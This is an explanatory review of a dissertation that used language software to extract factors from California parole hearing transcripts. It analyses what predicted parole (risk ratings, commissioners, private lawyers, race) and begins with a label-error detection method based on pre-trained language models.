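Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, turned this observation into a general method. Researchers call the answer that a person has attached to an example its label. A model trained on some of the examples can estimate how probable each label is for the others. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

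loss = −log(probability of the label)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives a label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The method sorts the examples from the highest loss to the lowest, and people recheck them from the top. For example, the method caught a review that someone had labelled as positive, even though it called a film a disappointment and its content "pretty horrible".

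Earlier researchers had mostly tested such methods by changing labels at random. Random mistakes are easy to find because they are unrelated to the text, so a model cannot learn a pattern from them and keeps giving the wrong labels a low probability. People, however, tend to make mistakes for a reason, such as a confusing phrase that misleads many readers in the same way. A model can learn that pattern and give the wrong label a high probability, which keeps the loss low.

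Chong and colleagues showed this with tweets in which experts had labeled each word as a noun, verb and so on. They replaced some of the experts' labels at random and others with wrong labels that paid online workers had given. On a correctly labeled test set, models trained on the random mistakes still did well, but the accuracy of models trained on the human mistakes fell steadily as the number of mistakes grew. In the hardest versions, the accuracy of these models appeared to rise when the test set contained the same kinds of mistakes.

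The researchers then looked for real mistakes in published datasets and compared their method with Confident Learning, a leading earlier technique. They used each method to pick 1,310 film reviews from a set of 25,000 and asked online workers to check them. The workers rejected the original label for 69 per cent of the reviews the new method picked, against 41 per cent for Confident Learning. For 1,000 Amazon product reviews, the figures were 66 and 51 per cent.

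These precision figures are generous because they include reviews on which the workers could not agree on a better label. Only 328 of the 1,310 film reviews had a clear correction, though that was still more than the 183 that Confident Learning found. Most of the improvement seems to come from using a pre-trained model, since adding Confident Learning to one changed little.

The method did less well on the parole data, where the researchers compared ordinary readers' labels with an expert's on 1,279 documents. When the program flagged as many labels as there were mistakes, 46 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong with a single model and 38 per cent with an average of three, compared with 31 per cent for Confident Learning. More than half of the flagged labels were correct, so a person still has to check each one, but that is much less work than rereading everything. By checking twice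 as many labels as there were mistakes, a reader using the three-model version would find 69 per cent of the mistakes.

Chong and colleagues warned against using the method to clean a test set for comparing models, because it may favour models similar to the one used for cleaning.

### What language models could do with law in 2021, and since

Hong and Daniel Ho helped write the law section of the 2021 report on foundation models. In one example, GPT-3 accepts one million dollars in damages for a Toyota Corolla that the seller never delivered. Damages for a broken contract normally cover the buyer's loss, and a Corolla costs a small fraction of that. The authors concluded that legal briefing, in which a lawyer sets out an argument for a court, was probably beyond the models of the time.

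These results are now out of date. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 can take in a whole hearing at once, so they no longer need a Reducer to shorten the text, and they can answer questions about it without a thousand hand-coded examples. Hong's own tests on short, deliberately difficult passages gave an early sign of this. Smaller models got about 30 per cent of the answers right without any examples, while GPT-3, after a few examples, got 90 to 100 per cent right on some problems. Measuring a current model's accuracy on parole hearings would still require reliable answers to compare it with, and trained readers sometimes disagreed on something as simple as the year of a candidate's last write-up.

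## What did the transcripts show about California parole decisions?

In Hong's data, the psychologist's risk rating predicted parole decisions more strongly than any other case factor. The odds of parole also varied with things candidates could do little about, such as which commissioner presided and whether a victim came to the hearing. Candidates with a private lawyer were granted parole much more often than those with a lawyer appointed by the Board. Race made little difference once Hong held the other measured factors constant, but Black and Latinx candidates were less likely to have private lawyers, and Black candidates got higher risk ratings.

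### The parole dataset

The analysis covers the 34,993 transcripts for which the team knew the outcome. They record hearings from 2007 to 2019 for 15,747 people serving life sentences, only 733 of them women. CDCR classifies 5,102 of the 15,747 as Black, 4,909 as Latinx, 3,931 as white and 1,805 as other.

The team asked parole lawyers, former candidates, advocacy groups, the Governor's staff and the Board which facts might matter, and listed 118. It dropped those that trained readers often disagreed on or that hardly varied between hearings. Readers recorded 55 factors by hand for 688 hearings. For the whole collection, Hong used a shorter list of 22, drawn from CDCR's records, the transcripts' title pages and the language software.

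| Source | Main factors |
|---|---|
| CDCR records | Race or ethnicity, private or appointed lawyer, first or later hearing, some details of the crime |
| Title pages | Prison, commissioner, candidate's sex, whether a victim or district attorney attended |
| Language software | Risk rating, job offer, last write-up, reading score, past gang membership, gang-related programme, other details of the crime |
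| Hand-read sample only | Letters of praise from prison staff, mental illness, claims of innocence, number of write-ups |

### How the regression works

Hong used logistic regression, which turns the weighted factors into a probability:

probability of a grant = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the value of a factor, such as 1 for a private lawyer and 0 for any other arrangement, and each b is the weight that best fits the past decisions. The adjusted odds ratio, e^b, is how much the factor multiplies the odds of parole when the other measured factors stay the same.

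The adjusted odds ratio for having a private lawyer is 2.11. If a candidate without one has a 20 per cent chance of parole, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.11 gives odds of 0.53, which is a chance of about 35 per cent (0.53 ÷ 1.53), less than double the original chance. The dissertation often describes odds ratios as if they were ratios of chances, for example when it says candidates with private lawyers are "2.2x as likely" to get parole. This makes some effects sound larger than they are.

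Hong fitted three versions of the model and tested each on hearings not used in the fitting. The score is how often the model gives a randomly chosen granted hearing a higher probability of parole than a randomly chosen denied one. Random guessing would score 0.50. The version with only CDCR's records and the title pages scored 0.73, and adding the facts from the language software raised this to 0.82. The version fitted to the 688 hand-read hearings used more factors but far fewer cases, and scored 0.80.

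### What predicted release

The table shows the main results for the full collection. The last column applies each odds ratio to a candidate who would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of parole.

| Factor | In the candidate's control? | Adjusted odds ratio | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk rating instead of low | Partly | 0.05 | 1% |
| Moderate risk rating instead of low | Partly | 0.23 | 5% |
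| Lenient commissioner instead of a strict one | No | 2.8 | 41% |
| Victim or representative attends | No | 0.42 | 10% |
| First parole hearing | No | 0.45 | 10% |
| Private lawyer | Partly | 2.11 | 35% |
| Prison mostly at maximum security | Partly | 0.57 | 12% |
| District attorney attends | No | 0.69 | 15% |
| Gang-related programme | Yes | 1.39 | 26% |
| Job offer | Yes | 1.38 | 26% |
| Ten more years without a write-up | Yes | 1.22 | 23% |

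Candidates could improve their odds of parole by finding a job or joining a programme, but these steps made less difference than the commissioner or the lawyer. The number of years served past the eligibility date made almost no difference. People convicted of sex offences had much lower odds than those convicted of first-degree murder (odds ratio 0.31).

In the hand-read sample, letters of praise from prison staff improved the odds of parole. Some commissioners asked about the 12 steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, and candidates who could not answer adequately had about a third of the odds of other candidates. Claiming innocence made no measurable difference. Neither did the special status for people who were young at the time of the crime, although the law requires commissioners to give youth "great weight". A moderate effect could easily go undetected in so few hearings.

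Hong concludes that factors outside the candidate's control carry too much weight and make parole arbitrary. The table only partly supports this. The strongest factor is a rating of how dangerous the candidate is. The law requires the Board to judge dangerousness, and the rating reflects the candidate's conduct as well as the psychologist's opinion. Victims have a legal right to speak, and district attorneys may choose to attend the hearings of people they consider most dangerous. A difference that depends on which commissioner presides is much harder to justify.

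### Differences between commissioners

The "strict" commissioner in the table is at the 10th percentile and had granted parole in 4.8 per cent of earlier hearings, while the "lenient" one is at the 90th percentile and had granted it in 34.4 per cent. Part of that gap comes from where and when they worked. A commissioner who mostly sat at Pelican Bay, a "supermax" prison, would grant parole less often than an equally lenient colleague at a medium-security prison, and commissioners granted parole more often in later years.

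Hong therefore ran another test that compared commissioners only within the same prison and year. A program randomly shuffled the hearings among the commissioners in each group, keeping the number each one held the same. It did this 10,000 times to estimate the range of grant rates that chance could produce for each of the 52 commissioners with at least 50 hearings. The actual rates of 14 commissioners fell outside their ranges, some above and some below. If all commissioners decided alike, the chance of even one falling outside would be at most 5 per cent.

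This is the dissertation's best evidence of inconsistency, because it does not rely on information that software extracted from the transcripts. The test assumes that cases at a given prison in a given year reach commissioners more or less at random. Hong argues that a hearing in June could just as well have taken place in May, under a different commissioner, but does not report checking whether strict and lenient commissioners saw candidates with similar records. The test also cannot show that the other 38 commissioners agree with one another, since chance alone could produce a wide range of results for a commissioner with few hearings.

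### Who has a private lawyer

Candidates had a private lawyer at about a fifth of the 32,367 hearings for which CDCR recorded the type of lawyer. (One passage in the dissertation swaps the totals for hearings with and without a private lawyer.) White candidates had a private lawyer at 27.2 per cent of their hearings, compared with 18.3 per cent for Latinx candidates and 17.7 per cent for Black candidates. This racial gap remained when Hong compared people with similar crimes, records and job offers. Women had private lawyers at 43.6 per cent of their hearings and men at 20.0 per cent.

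The odds ratio of 2.11 doesn't prove that private lawyers are better. Candidates with job offers were also more likely to have a private lawyer, probably because both depend on outside help. A family that can pay for a lawyer may also be able to offer housing, and people with strong cases may be more willing to spend the money. The regression can adjust for job offers but not for support that the team didn't measure.

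Some lawyers in the data took private clients at some hearings and Board appointments at others. Comparing the same lawyer in both roles would help separate the effect of the lawyer's skill from the effect of how the Board pays and appoints lawyers, but Hong does not report such a comparison.

### How lawyers and candidates speak

Private lawyers spoke about 2,290 words per hearing, compared with 1,290 for appointed lawyers. Their clients also spoke more, about 6,610 words compared with 5,380. (The dissertation's table reverses these columns, but its text and charts make the direction clear.) Private lawyers used slightly longer sentences, 15.2 words compared with 14.9, and slightly more advanced vocabulary.

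Hong then looked for the words that best separated the two groups. For each word, the method compares the odds that a private lawyer and an appointed lawyer would use it, then divides the difference by its margin of error so that rare words do not dominate. Private lawyers used more legal terms. The words typical of appointed lawyers included "uh", "um", "yes" and "sir", as well as "inaudible", which court reporters write when they cannot make out the speech. The ten words most typical of appointed lawyers were all associated with lower odds of parole.

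In another test, a legal expert who had not seen the data listed 17 terms a parole lawyer might be expected to use, such as "objection" and the names of leading cases. Appointed lawyers used 14 of them less often. Six of the terms predicted the outcome, and five of those six predicted a favourable one.

Candidates who spoke more also did better. With other factors held constant, the odds of parole were 22 per cent higher for candidates at the 90th percentile, who spoke 9,993 words, than for those at the 10th, who spoke 1,592. The odds were lower when the commissioner spoke more, but how much lawyers spoke did not clearly predict the outcome. How much people speak may be a result of how the hearing is going, since a commissioner with doubts probably asks more questions and one who is already persuaded may let the candidate talk.

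### What the data show about race

Race could affect a parole decision directly or through another factor, such as a risk rating. The odds ratios below compare Black and Latinx candidates with white candidates.

| Outcome | Black | Latinx |
|---|---|---|
| Parole, with all measured factors constant | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Parole, including racial differences in risk ratings | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Having a private lawyer | 0.59 | 0.55 |

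The 0.95 for Black candidates is close enough to 1 that it could be due to chance. The 0.91 for Latinx candidates is statistically significant, but the effect disappeared when Hong looked only at hearings from 2014 onwards or replaced the reading score with education level. Adding measures of speech also made it too small to distinguish from chance. One passage in the dissertation says that Latinx candidates are about half as likely as white candidates to get parole, and gives the figure as 0.55. This contradicts the main results, and the 0.55 matches the figure for having a private lawyer.

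The risk rating matters more for Black candidates. Psychologists gave them higher ratings than white candidates whose other measured facts were similar. Holding the rating constant hides the effect of this difference, but Hong also ran a version of the analysis that used only the part of each rating that the candidate's race, crime, record and other facts did not predict. The odds ratio for Black candidates then fell to 0.84, which would lower a 20 per cent chance of parole to about 17 per cent. Young and Pearlman reached a similar conclusion about California in 2022. *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, by Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, summarises them as finding that the Board's reliance on risk assessments has indirect racial effects.

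Differences in who has a private lawyer probably explain less of the racial gap than Hong's conclusion implies. A private lawyer might raise a candidate's chance of parole by 15 percentage points, from 20 to 35 per cent, but Black candidates are only about 9 percentage points less likely than white candidates to have one. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 1.4 percentage points between the groups' grant rates, even if the lawyer causes the whole improvement.

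The effect of speaking time is smaller still. Latinx candidates spoke on average 1,058 fewer words than white candidates, and Hong suggests that race affects outcomes partly by determining who gets heard. But by Hong's estimate, a difference of that size would change a 20 per cent chance of parole by less than half a percentage point. The regression also does not include whether a candidate spoke through an interpreter.

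Bell's earlier study of young offenders found a much larger direct gap. The odds of parole were 2.7 times lower for Black candidates than for others, according to the University of Oregon's *Study finds parole 'a roll of the dice'*. That study covered a narrower group over only 18 months, so both results could be right. Any figure for racial disparity in California parole should therefore include whom it covers and what the researchers held constant.

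### Testing the results

Hong repeated the analysis in several ways. One version replaced the commissioners' past grant rates with a separate term for each commissioner, and another used a separate term for each prison. The odds ratio for a private lawyer stayed between 2.11 and 2.13. Women's advantage over men disappeared in the prison version, but California holds men and women in different prisons, so the data can hardly separate the effect of gender from the effect of the prison.

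The hand-read sample and the full collection gave almost the same result for the risk rating. In the sample, the odds ratio for having a private lawyer was 1.71, but a result that large would occur about 6 per cent of the time even if private lawyers made no difference. The sample is therefore consistent with the larger analysis but does not confirm it. Leaving out 119 hearings in which the Board may have relied on confidential information changed the results little.

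Extraction errors are harder to deal with. Random mistakes in a factor usually make its effect look smaller, which may be why each year without a write-up raises the odds by 6 per cent in the hand-read sample but by only 2 per cent in the full collection. Hong expects errors to understate effects slightly, but they can also exaggerate the effects of other factors. If the software misreads a risk rating, the analysis will attribute some of the rating's effect to factors that tend to go with a low rating, such as a job offer.

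Many people also appear more than once in the 34,993 hearings. Hong does not mention correcting for this when describing the method, so the results may be less certain than they look.

Hong acknowledges that even with these checks, the regression cannot prove cause. It compares people who differ in ways the team did not measure, including how they explained their crimes. Hong measured how much candidates said and how complex their speech was, but not whether they sounded sorry. Work by Büschken and colleagues suggests that such differences matter. They had the language model GPT-4.1 rate remorse, evasiveness and other features of candidates' speech at hearings in Nevada and Kentucky. The ratings strongly predicted decisions, and including them changed the estimated effects of race, age and type of crime.

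### Other studies and the response

Dalke and McConnell, in *The Language of Punishment*, used a design better suited to finding causes. They studied 11,704 California hearings from 2007 to 2010, comparing those just before and just after Marsy's Law took effect. Candidates on either side of that date should be much alike, so a sudden change in decisions is probably due to the law. (Hong thanks Isaac Dalke in the dissertation, but the study is separate.)

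The law did not change how many people got parole, but it doubled the average wait after a denial. Commissioners deliberated longer and gave shorter explanations with less moral language. Dalke and McConnell found no difference between Black and white candidates in the law's effect on grants, and some evidence of longer waits for Hispanic candidates. The finding on grants does not contradict Hong, since a law can affect two groups equally and leave an existing gap in place. The findings on waits show a limit of Hong's main regression, which treats a three-year denial and a fifteen-year denial as the same outcome.

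Hong describes the dissertation as the first large-scale analysis of parole. Laqueur and Venancio had already used computer text analysis on California hearings in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* (2019), but they covered a narrower range of case factors than Hong did.

Hong's website lists a 2023 working paper with Bell, Voss and others, *Using Machine Learning to Investigate Attorneys and Commissioners at Parole-Release Hearings*. It seems to have appeared in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2025 as *Using Machine Learning to Scrutinize Parole Release Hearings*. Büschken and colleagues cite the article as a study of lawyers' language.

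The Board is not known to have responded publicly to these findings, and no known law or policy is based on them. California officials were already looking at the same problems. A state committee on criminal law discussed the pay and training of appointed parole lawyers in 2020, and the Legislative Analyst's Office (2023) published a report on equity in parole hearings two months before Hong finished the dissertation.

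Bell and three other researchers, not including Hong, have since received $75,000 to study California hearings from 2007 to the present, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Using Machine Learning to Analyze Equity in Parole-Release Decisions*. Two of them, AJ Alvero and Jake Searcy, also worked on the 2023 paper.
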